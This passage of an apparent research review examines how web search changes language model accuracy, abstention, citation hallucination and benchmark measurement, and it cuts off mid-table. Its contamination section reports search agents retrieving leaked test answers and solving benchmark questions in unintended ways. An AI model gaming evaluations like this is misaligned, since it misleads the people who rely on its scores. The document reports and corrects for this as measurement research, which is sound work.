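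The KINA team preferred questions that test applied reasoning to ones that test recall. One sample question gives measurements of a planetary nebula (a shell of gas thrown off by a dying star) and asks how many ionizing photons its central star emits per second. The visible-light and radio data give answers that differ by a factor of about 200. The solver has to know that dust blocks visible light but hardly affects radio waves, and so choose the radio result. The question supplies the formula and every number, so a search could add little beyond that principle or the paper the question is based on.

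### A fact to find or a judgement to make

The difference probably arises because each KINA question has a fixed answer with a published source, so one good page can settle whether a statement is true. No page gives the percentage of extremely conscientious Germans, and no single page fully answers a worried relative. For questions like these, search returns fragments, and a model that gives one of them too much weight can end up further from the truth, much as a misleading paragraph led to wrong short factual answers on PopQA.

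Another estimation question asks what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. A search could easily return the share who smoke now, which is much lower. If a model averaged its own estimate with that figure, its answer could become less accurate.

| Model's own estimate | Error | Error after finding 14% | Error after finding 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 4 points | 15 points | 1 point |
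| 18% | 22 points | 24 points | 10 points |

If a model's own estimate has signed error e, the retrieved figure has signed error r, and the model gives that figure weight w, the new error is (1 − w)e + wr. The bad figure raises the better model's error by 11 points and the worse model's by 2, while the good figure lowers them by 3 and 12. Retrieval can therefore do more harm to models that estimate well, as it can to models with high closed-book accuracy in the search-gain formula.

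Anchoring is psychologists' term for the way a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments found similar effects in language models. In one of them, models resisted the number when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. This finding doesn't fit the estimation test neatly, because the models in that test were badly overconfident, with 95% ranges that contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. But the range a model states may not reflect how firmly it holds to its estimate.

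The medical study has a clearer example of a model relying too heavily on one retrieved number. GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a paper that had used that dose. That paper measured how the body processes the drug, not whether the dose was safe.

Search can help with some forecasts, which also require weighing many facts. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested four models on 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, one model correctly answered no, but it answered yes when given news snippets about record highs and analysts' targets of 6,100. Average accuracy across the four models was 63.7% without news and 62.2% with it. With news, accuracy rose by 12 points in finance and fell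 by 14 in entertainment, but each topic had only 25 questions.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) got a much better result by letting models choose their own searches and follow up on what they found. They measured forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 64 live markets that closed in August 2025, search improved the score from 0.361 to 0.100. On a standard set of past questions, running three queries chosen in advance hardly improved the score (0.1230 to 0.1217), while the best adaptive search reached 0.1140.

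The live markets depended on recent news that the models could not have learned in training. Many of the estimation questions concern old data, such as the American health survey of 2017–2018, and the models may already have learned most of what the web contains about them. The benefit of search may therefore depend more on whether it can supply facts the model lacks than on whether the question calls for judgement.

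The evidence for displacement in estimates is still indirect. Hobor and colleagues don't report which pages their models read, so nobody has checked whether a retrieved figure made the estimates less accurate. Nor has anyone tested the same model on both kinds of question with the same search tool and effort. Another possible explanation is how the text reaches the model. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on KINA with its own search tool, but when Kim, Sohn and colleagues gave it passages from their fixed collection, its score fell by 2.6 points on medical exam questions and 5.0 on published clinical cases. Both tests were multiple-choice, like KINA. After the researchers improved the queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, each loss shrank to 1 point.

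## Unanswerable questions and the decision to search

The population statistics in the estimation test were unpublished, but each had a true value. Some questions have no answer, and a model should say so however many pages it finds. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Search made the models much better at answering the answerable questions and, in most cases, slightly worse at declining to answer the unanswerable ones. An audit of commercial products examined when models choose to search, and a third test measured how often long, cited answers contain claims their sources don't support.

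### Three kinds of question with no answer

The test set has 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The unanswerable ones come from older tests and are of three kinds:

- **Answer unknown:** questions about future events or unsolved problems, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- **False premise:** questions that assume something untrue, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- **Underspecified:** questions that leave out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

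For each unanswerable question, the researchers looked for an answerable one of similar length and meaning, so that models could not tell the two groups apart by topic. The tiger question, for example, is paired with one about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Some of the answers go out of date quickly. One question asks where the last World Cup took place, and the listed answer, Qatar, became wrong in the summer of 2026.

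Nine models answered every question without search and then with up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. On unanswerable questions, a model scored a point if it abstained, which included asking for clarification or pointing out the problem with the question. GPT-4o mini graded the replies. In a check of 100 replies, it agreed with a human annotator on 84.

### What search did to abstention

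Xie and colleagues report that search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative increase of 24.0%, and lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative decrease of 12.8%.

Most of that loss comes from one model. Hermes3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with search. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by 12.6 points.

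| Kind of question | Abstention without search | Abstention with search | Change, all nine models | Change without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | −4.6 points | +0.4 points |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | −8.9 points | −3.8 points |
| Underspecified | 27.7% | 22.0% | −5.7 points | −4.0 points |

For most models, search did no harm on questions about the future or unsolved problems. It did hurt on vague questions and questions with false premises, probably because a search can return something that looks like an answer. For example, a page about Atlanta or Tbilisi seems to settle the question about Georgia. But even without search, the models answered nearly three-quarters of the vague questions, so search is only a small part of that problem.

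Search did far more harm in Google's stereotype test, where the right response was also to abstain. Search may have harmed these models less partly because they could choose not to use it, unlike the service in that test, but the questions and models also differed.

Whether search is worthwhile depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. If their share is u, search changes the overall score by 13.3(1 − u) − 7.0u points, which is positive until u reaches about 66%. The real share is probably far lower. But this calculation counts an invented answer as no worse than a missed one. If an invented answer is five times as bad, the break-even share drops to about 28%.

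### The price of a correct answer

Xie and colleagues define over-searching as searching on after it has stopped improving the result. To measure it, they calculate "tokens per correctness", the total cost of all replies divided by the number of correct ones, where a justified abstention counts as correct. The cost of a reply is

cost = w + 0.25r + 500s

where w is the number of tokens the model writes, r the number it reads and s the number of searches. A model that writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once has a cost of 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200. If half its replies are right, each correct one costs 2,400. On average, search doubled the cost per correct reply from 382 to 765.

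The weight of 500 looks too low. The researchers base it on a price of $5 per 1,000 searches and GPT-4o mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million output tokens. For a cheap model, search therefore costs considerably more than the doubling suggests.

The benefit of search levelled off quickly for OpenAI's o4-mini. Its overall accuracy, the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, was 57.4% without search, 59.9% with at most one search and 60.9% with at most three. Raising the limit from three searches to 19 brought no further gain, but increased the cost per correct reply from 4,661 to 9,120. Between no search and a limit of 19, abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. The costs are hard to interpret because the main comparison gives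 only 1,020 for the same model with a limit of ten, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

They also tried to count the unnecessary searches directly. For each correct reply, they cut the search history in steps to find the shortest version that still led the model to a correct reply. Six models made 0.62 searches per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. This overstates the excess because every extra cut gives the model another chance to be right by luck, and because a search that confirms an uncertain answer counts as unnecessary even though the model had no way to check the answer beforehand.

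### More reasoning and noisier sources

Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes over-searching worse. When they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and its abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. Those changes amount to about three and seven questions out of 594 and could easily be due to chance. The cost per correct reply almost tripled, from 517 to 1,492, but it includes reasoning tokens, so it would have risen even if the model had searched no more.

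The evidence on sources is stronger. The researchers gave six models four different places to search.

| Source | Accuracy, answerable | Abstention, unanswerable | Cost per correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 copy | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Web pages, Wikipedia removed | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

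A correct reply cost 3.6 times as much with the collection of miscellaneous web pages as with current Wikipedia, because the models kept searching when the results were poor, though accuracy was barely lower. Models using live web search were the most accurate but the worst at declining to answer unanswerable questions, perhaps because the whole web is more likely to contain a page that seems to answer any question.

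The researchers had a model sort the retrieved pages into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The tested models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the pages seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all the pages indicated there was none. Only 13% to 22% of the pages indicated there was no answer, since people rarely write a page to say that something is unknown or doesn't exist.

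These pages may not be the only reason models abstain. A famous unsolved problem has many pages that call it unsolved, but a model would probably recognise it without them. When the researchers added ten artificial pages of this kind per question to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, although the search program may have ranked those pages too low for the models to see them.

Changing the prompt to tell models that abstaining is a valid response did more, raising abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowering accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Both gains are larger than the loss that search caused in a typical model. Xie and colleagues tested these prompts only with search, so the prompts may improve abstention just as much without it.

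### When five commercial products search

Xie and colleagues gave most of their models the same search program. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (October 2026), Pathirage and Srijomkwan audited how five commercial products use their own vendors' search tools. They tested the products on 400 multiple-choice questions, each with a "not enough information" option.

Half the questions concern news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data end. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. The other half are common knowledge, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Each of the five models answered at least 98.5% of the common-knowledge questions correctly without search, so searching for them is mostly unnecessary.

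| Product | Searched, common knowledge | Searched, news | News accuracy, no search | News accuracy, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 37% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 24% | 83% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% (unverified) | 64% (unverified) | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not measurable | not measurable | 32% | 59% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only 2 of the 200 common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched too little, answering without a search on 152 of the 191 news questions for which it returned a usable reply. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of those 152, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that the model often detected that it lacked the fact but didn't search for it. It might also choose the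 abstention option readily.

The wording of the questions explains part of the pattern. About 58% of the news questions contain a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest", but only one common-knowledge question does. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such a cue and 82% of those without, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched far more often on news questions without a cue than on common-knowledge questions, so they must have responded to something else, such as an unfamiliar name or a very specific figure.

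The audit has no questions about old, obscure facts. One MSQA question, for example, is about the date of a medical congress in Tver in 1871. It has no word like "recent" to prompt a search, and the fact is stable enough that a model could answer from memory. How often these products would search for such facts is still unknown.

### Faults in the audit

Pathirage and Srijomkwan later checked their code and found that the products had received different instructions. The shared prompt told models to search only for current information or "obscure facts you do not know". GPT-5 mini's prompt lacked that sentence, and Grok's contained a stray line about extracting invoice data. The missing sentence could partly explain why GPT-5 mini searched so often. The instruction is unlikely to explain why Mistral searched so rarely, because Grok received it too and searched on 90% of the news questions.

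The code also detected searches unreliably. It recorded a search by Gemini whenever the reply contained a candidate answer, which every reply does, so Gemini appeared to search on all 400 questions. For Claude, it recorded a search whenever the reply had more than one block of content. Nobody checked this rule against the raw replies, which the researchers had not saved.

Claude's accuracy is doubtful too. It abstained on 79 of the 124 news questions on which it apparently searched, and in 31 of those cases its stated reason was that the date was in the future or fictional. A 100-token output limit may have kept the search results from reaching its final answer. Only the search rates of GPT-5 mini, Grok and Mistral are worth using, and the researchers judged the detection code for these plausible without testing it.

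Some questions are faulty as well. A few refer to "the article" without naming it, so no search could answer them. One gives the date of a television premiere as "Sunday, November 18, 2025", which was a Tuesday. Others are easy to guess. If a question asks for a precious metal, for instance, gold and silver are the obvious guesses. Without search, models were right 69% to 79% of the time when they chose to answer a news question.

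### Unsupported claims in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a model may write one without abstaining on any of them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three answers, with another model writing a follow-up question after each of the first two. The prompts included an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

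The researchers sampled up to five claims per answer and checked whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, even if it was true but had an invented citation, so the figures are higher than the share of false statements. For programming, they counted the answers that used software packages or functions that don't exist.

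| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly in two comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and 3.3 for Opus on programming. Each rise is a little over one standard error, so neither is good evidence that search did harm. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases also varied when Fan and colleagues changed only its reasoning effort, from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

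Search eliminated most invented citations. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the source didn't support remained common, at 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. In one example, a claim cites a real paper about the SimpleQA test but describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when they were required to have answers that do not change over time.

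The gap between the two models may come from what they cite. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, many of them PDF files that the models could not open from their search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and a short excerpt can easily get the details wrong. The automatic checker is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right, but 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question.

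Errors also carry over within a conversation. When models answered research questions, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later in the conversation, depending on the model. Xie and colleagues found a related effect in GPT-4o mini, which abstained less often on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones.

### What a rule for searching needs

A rule has to apply the search-gain formula to one question at a time, so that p, g and h (closed-book accuracy, repair rate and damage rate) become chances for that question. If c is the cost of searching, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would just justify it, searching is worthwhile when

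p < (g − c) / (g + h)

With the rates Claude Haiku 4.5 showed on Kale's easily found facts (g = 0.67, h = 0.14) and a search cost of c = 0.05, the model should search whenever its answer has less than a 77% chance of being right. For a fact that search would seldom find (g = 0.10, with the same h and c), the threshold drops to 21%. A model with a 50% chance of being right should therefore search in the easy case but not in the hard one. If a question has no answer, g is zero, and searching can only cost money or spoil a correct abstention.

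A rule for when to search therefore needs estimates of p and of what the web is likely to contain. PopQA's popularity rule uses page views as a proxy for p, and words such as "recent" are a reasonable sign that a question is about news. Neither helps much with questions that have a false premise. Having the model first judge whether a question is answerable helped in Xie and colleagues' tests, raising abstention by 11.3 points and lowering accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. A rule must also specify when to stop searching, which for o4-mini was after about three searches.

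Most models were badly overconfident on MSQA's questions about local facts, so their stated confidence is a poor estimate of p there. Under the 77% threshold, a model that reports 95% confidence but has a 35% chance of being right would skip a search it needs.

Fan and colleagues offer a reason for this overconfidence. They asked models about obscure works, such as the dimensions of a painting by the artist Abir Karmakar, and about works they had made up. The models usually abstained on the invented works and guessed more often about the real ones. An invented title has no trace in the training data, while an obscure real one has a little, enough to prompt a guess. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, calls this a "dangerous middle zone". Long-tail facts fall in this zone, and a search could often supply them.

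Other signals may work better. Pathirage and Srijomkwan cite earlier studies which found that large models' probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched their accuracy reasonably well, and that a little extra training improved models' estimates of their own uncertainty. A system can also ask the model the same question several times and search if the answers disagree, as REALM-Retrieve does in part. But the model can make the same mistake each time, and comparing its answers doesn't show whether a search would find the right one. Even a good estimate of uncertainty helps only if it leads to a search, and Mistral Small's abstentions usually did not lead to one.

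## Measuring the gain fairly: what LiveBrowseComp found

A rule for when to search depends on estimates of p, g and h, which come from tests that compare a model with and without search. In these tests, answers that the model already knew, or got right by luck on a second attempt, can be counted as gains from search. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu checked whether models already knew answers in the tests developers use to rank search agents, which are models that search repeatedly and open pages before answering. They then built a new test of 335 questions that models could hardly answer from memory.

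### Scores with the tools removed

The main test they examined is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its 1,266 questions ask for facts that are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for the name of a school and gives clues such as a three-day event it held in 2002. The question writers made sure that another person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent couldn't answer the questions.

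The researchers gave six recent models four tests without tools: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, the academic test Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and GAIA, a set of tasks for assistants that use tools. The models solved 38.9% of the questions on average, with a range of 20.4% to 62.0% depending on the model and the test. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% and gained 49.4.

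These figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts was right (pass@4). If a model has a chance q of being right on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − (1 − q)⁴, so a question it gets right one time in ten has a 34% chance of counting as solved. MiniMax scored 44.5%, but its accuracy on single attempts could have been anywhere from 11%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 44.5%, if it got each one right all four times.

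This makes the gain from search hard to interpret. With tools, MiniMax averaged 60.4% on single attempts and solved 73.0% under pass@4. Its single-attempt gain could be between 16 and 49 points, and the published gain of 28.5 points doesn't narrow that range. Extra attempts tend to help a model that guesses differently each time more than one that keeps finding the same page, so pass@4 probably understates what search adds. A user gets one answer, so the average over attempts better reflects their experience.

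The runs with and without tools differed in more than web search. The prompt for the runs without tools told models to give their best guess when uncertain. In those runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had its reasoning switched off, so part of its 49.4-point gain may come from reasoning. The agents with tools could run Python code as well as search, which may have helped on some HLE questions.

### Searching after the evidence is gone

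The next experiment used a fixed collection of 100,195 documents from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which mixes supporting pages for 830 of the BrowseComp questions with distractors. The LiveBrowseComp team removed every supporting page and let the agents search the rest. The scores are again pass@4.

| Model | No tools | Search, supporting pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
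| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

On average, the agents failed at least three-quarters of the questions they had solved without tools. GPT-3 did about as badly on PopQA, losing two-thirds of its correct answers when the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer.

The researchers conclude that fruitless searching leads agents away from correct answers they already had. The instructions may also explain part of the drop. Most of the search agents had a prompt that asked for evidence from credible sources and told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed this prompt and found no support might withhold its answer, which would be reasonable but scored as wrong. Running both conditions with the same prompt would separate the two explanations.

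To see how agents search, the researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved page, and this share passed 60% in later rounds. They call this pattern "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence", in which the agent guesses from memory and then searches for confirmation.

Guessing first can be reasonable. BrowseComp questions describe a thing without naming it, so a good human searcher would also think of candidates and look them up. The rise in later rounds may only mean that long searches come from hard questions. A more serious problem is that agents often didn't use the good pages they found. After an agent retrieved a supporting page, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

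### Questions about the last 90 days

Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the team built the test. The facts come from six constantly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. The team left out widely reported events, which models might pick up in later training, and figures that could still change, such as box-office totals.

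Annotators then wrote questions that take several steps to answer. One asks for the title of a film about diaspora whose director and lead actor are the same artist, made by two companies, one of them named after a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. Three people tried to solve each question, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Other checkers dropped a question if it could be answered with older pages in place of all the recent ones.

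Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table gives average scores over four attempts with search for six of the eleven models.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 points |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 points |
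| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 points |

Across all eleven models, the drop ranged from 13.8 to 35.8 points, lower than the 25 to 40 points given in the paper's abstract.

With closed-book accuracy this close to zero, a LiveBrowseComp score almost directly measures the repair rate on recent, obscure facts. But the test can't measure the damage rate, because a model that scores below 2% without tools has at most six correct answers that search could turn wrong.

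The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of prior knowledge, and their comparison with human searchers supports this. A separate group of people using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, in similar times. Two other causes could also contribute. All the agents used one search service, which may index new and obscure pages poorly. BrowseComp has also been public for over a year, and the researchers describe no step to stop agents from finding its answers online.

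The LiveBrowseComp paper also argues that rankings on older tests no longer predict how well a model searches. DeepSeek v3.2 moved from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp, and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. But the rank correlation between the two tests is still 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, that difference could easily be chance.

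### Changing only the search

To measure what search adds, a test should run the same model on the same questions twice and change only the search tool. The prompt should give the same instructions about guessing in both runs, because a model told to guess will score higher than one told to be careful. Reasoning effort should also stay the same, or a gain from longer thinking will look like a gain from search. Researchers also need to check what each model received, because faulty test software in the audit of five commercial products gave them different instructions and no one noticed at first.

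Each comparison should report the closed-book score, which is the model's accuracy without search. One model might score 60% with search by finding most of what it needs and another by remembering most of it, and the two would do very differently on unfamiliar questions.

Running each condition several times shows how much answers vary by chance. If 8% of a model's correct closed-book answers turn out wrong on a second closed-book run, then a damage rate of 14% with search is mostly ordinary variation. The average over runs should be the main score. A report that also gives pass@4 should give it for both conditions.

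Scoring should also credit abstention, because search tends to make models answer more often. Suppose a model without search gets 40 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 50. With search, it gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and declines 5. Its accuracy rises by 10 points, but its net score (right minus wrong) falls from 30 to 5. A user who doesn't check the answers might well prefer the version without search.

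Asking about recent events reduces the effect of a model's prior knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LiveNewsBench*, generated questions automatically from news articles and checked 200 of them by hand. Without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46.5% of the Seal-Hard questions but 20.5% of the news questions. Some of that 20.5% comes from good guessing. For example, when asked which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock in 2025, many models named the CIA because it has a long record of covert operations abroad.

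Questions about recent facts also become less useful as newer models train on newer text, and writing them by hand is expensive. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), AI agents collect new facts, filter out the well-known ones and write the questions. But a test of recent facts can't replace a test of old, obscure ones, such as the burial customs in MSQA. For old facts, researchers can report the closed-book score beside the search score, and date each question and its source so that readers can see which facts might have been in a model's training data.

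### Why the results should be paired

When a model answers the same questions with and without search, each question gives a pair of results. Two tests can show the same gain but provide very different evidence for it. In both of these invented examples, a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly without search and 530 with it.

| | Few answers changed | Many answers changed |
|---|---|---|
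| Right both times | 470 | 230 |
| Repaired | 60 | 300 |
| Damaged | 30 | 270 |
| Wrong both times | 440 | 200 |
| Search gain | +3 points | +3 points |
| McNemar's test, p | 0.002 | 0.21 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If search made no difference to accuracy, a changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. With R repaired and D damaged answers, the test statistic is

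χ² = (R − D)² / (R + D)

This gives 900/90 = 10 in the first case and 900/570 = 1.58 in the second. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur in about 0.2% of runs of 90 coin tosses, while one at least as uneven as 300 to 270 would occur in about 21% of runs of 570. The first gain is therefore almost certainly real, but the second could easily be due to chance.

Subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does, raises the second p-value to 0.22. When few answers change, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses one.

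A researcher who had only the two totals, 500 and 530, would have to treat the runs as unrelated. The usual test would then give p = 0.18 in both cases and miss the real gain in the first. Pairing helps because most of the variation in scores comes from differences in question difficulty, and comparing the two runs on each question removes it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the differences question by question.

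The second example is deliberately extreme, because its two runs disagree on 57% of the questions, while two unrelated runs with similar scores would disagree on at most about half. The more outcomes search changes, the more questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, a test needs about 800 questions if search changes 9% of outcomes, and about 5,000 if it changes 57%. Many of the tests of search on culture and reasoning have fewer than 1,100 questions, so they would often miss a small gain or loss.

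The four counts in the table are also worth publishing because readers can use them to calculate the repair and damage rates, which they cannot do from CulturALL's totals, for example. When each condition has several runs, researchers can average the runs for each question and apply a paired t-test to the differences between conditions.

Comparing many models also raises the risk of false positives, because at the usual 5% threshold about one comparison in twenty will look significant when there is no real difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ranked six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which model was better were supported only after both pairing the results and correcting for the number of comparisons. The method can also account for groups of related questions, such as BLEnD's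 many versions of the same template.

### Questions a model has already failed

Test writers often keep only the questions that a model gets wrong. This makes the test harder, but it also makes the model seem to improve on any second attempt, with or without search.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 500 questions and no chance on another 500. On the first attempt it gets about 250 right, and the test writers keep only the 750 it missed. The model can still answer about 250 of these half the time, so on a second attempt, with nothing changed, it gets about 125 of the 750 right, or 17%. If it had used search on the second attempt, search would seem to have raised its score from 0% to 17%.

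More generally, if q is the chance of a correct answer on a question, the expected score on the second attempt is

average of q(1 − q) / average of (1 − q)

taken over all the original questions. It is zero only if the model has no chance on any of the questions kept. Requiring more failures shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. If the writers kept only questions that the model had failed three times, its score on the next attempt would still be about 6%.

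The remedy is to rerun the model without search on the final set of questions and use that score as the baseline. Both the baseline and the search score can then include answers the model got right by luck on a second attempt.

Even with a fresh baseline, the measured gain may be correct for the kept questions but too large for the ones people usually ask, because the kept questions are still the ones on which the model knew least. CulturALL and MSQA both have this weakness, since their writers revised questions that models found easy. Selection can also make the measured gain too small. BrowseComp's writers confirmed that models failed with browsing too, which removed some of the questions search would have helped with.

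*REDSearcher* (2026), which describes the agent software that the LiveBrowseComp researchers used, removes training questions that a model can answer without tools. This makes sense in training, where the aim is to make the model practise searching, but a test built the same way would exaggerate the value of search. The LiveBrowseComp researchers instead screened their questions using human checks and publication dates, so keeping a question did not depend on whether a model happened to get it wrong.

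### Pages that publish the answers

An agent that searches the web may find a copy of the test it is taking. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three agents from the AI search company Perplexity in 2025. The agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of questions in the factual test SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% in the science test GPQA.

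Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 points. That is only about half a point over the whole of HLE, but Hugging Face isn't the only possible source. Limiting the search to pages from before each test's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, which suggests that later copies and discussions had helped. The date limit is imperfect, since it also removes useful new pages and can miss pages without a recorded date.

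*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports far more leaks in medical exams. Alibaba's open agent Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers online to 507 of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian entrance exams. It scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. With search, it got about 95% of the 507 right and 85% of the rest. If it had done no better on the 507 than on the others, its gain would have been about 12 points instead of 15. Leaks therefore probably explain a modest part of the gain, and more if the 507 questions were harder than average.

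Wang and colleagues report that leaks raise scores by up to 4%, which seems to overstate their evidence. The figure appears to come from 149 HLE questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no link to a site known to host tests. But it found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points to its score.

A high rate of leaks also doesn't necessarily mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it had little to gain from the leaked answers.

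Researchers can block known copies, log every page an agent reads, and check the log afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how to correct a score once leaks turn up. A better detection method flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a group of Claude agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the pages and ran those questions again. The agents got 8 of the 11 right again, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 were still right. Marking every flagged answer wrong, as Anthropic did for the single-agent scores, probably overcorrects. Even the re-run may be slightly too strict, because re-running only questions that were answered correctly the first time can never raise a score.

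### One search pipeline or each vendor's own

A test can send every model's queries through one pipeline, with the same search engine, page reader and limits, or let each model use its developer's own search tool. A shared pipeline shows which model makes the best use of the same search results, while the developers' tools show which product gives the best answers. The two methods can rank models in opposite orders.

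| LiveNewsBench accuracy | Shared pipeline | Vendor's own search |
|---|---|---|
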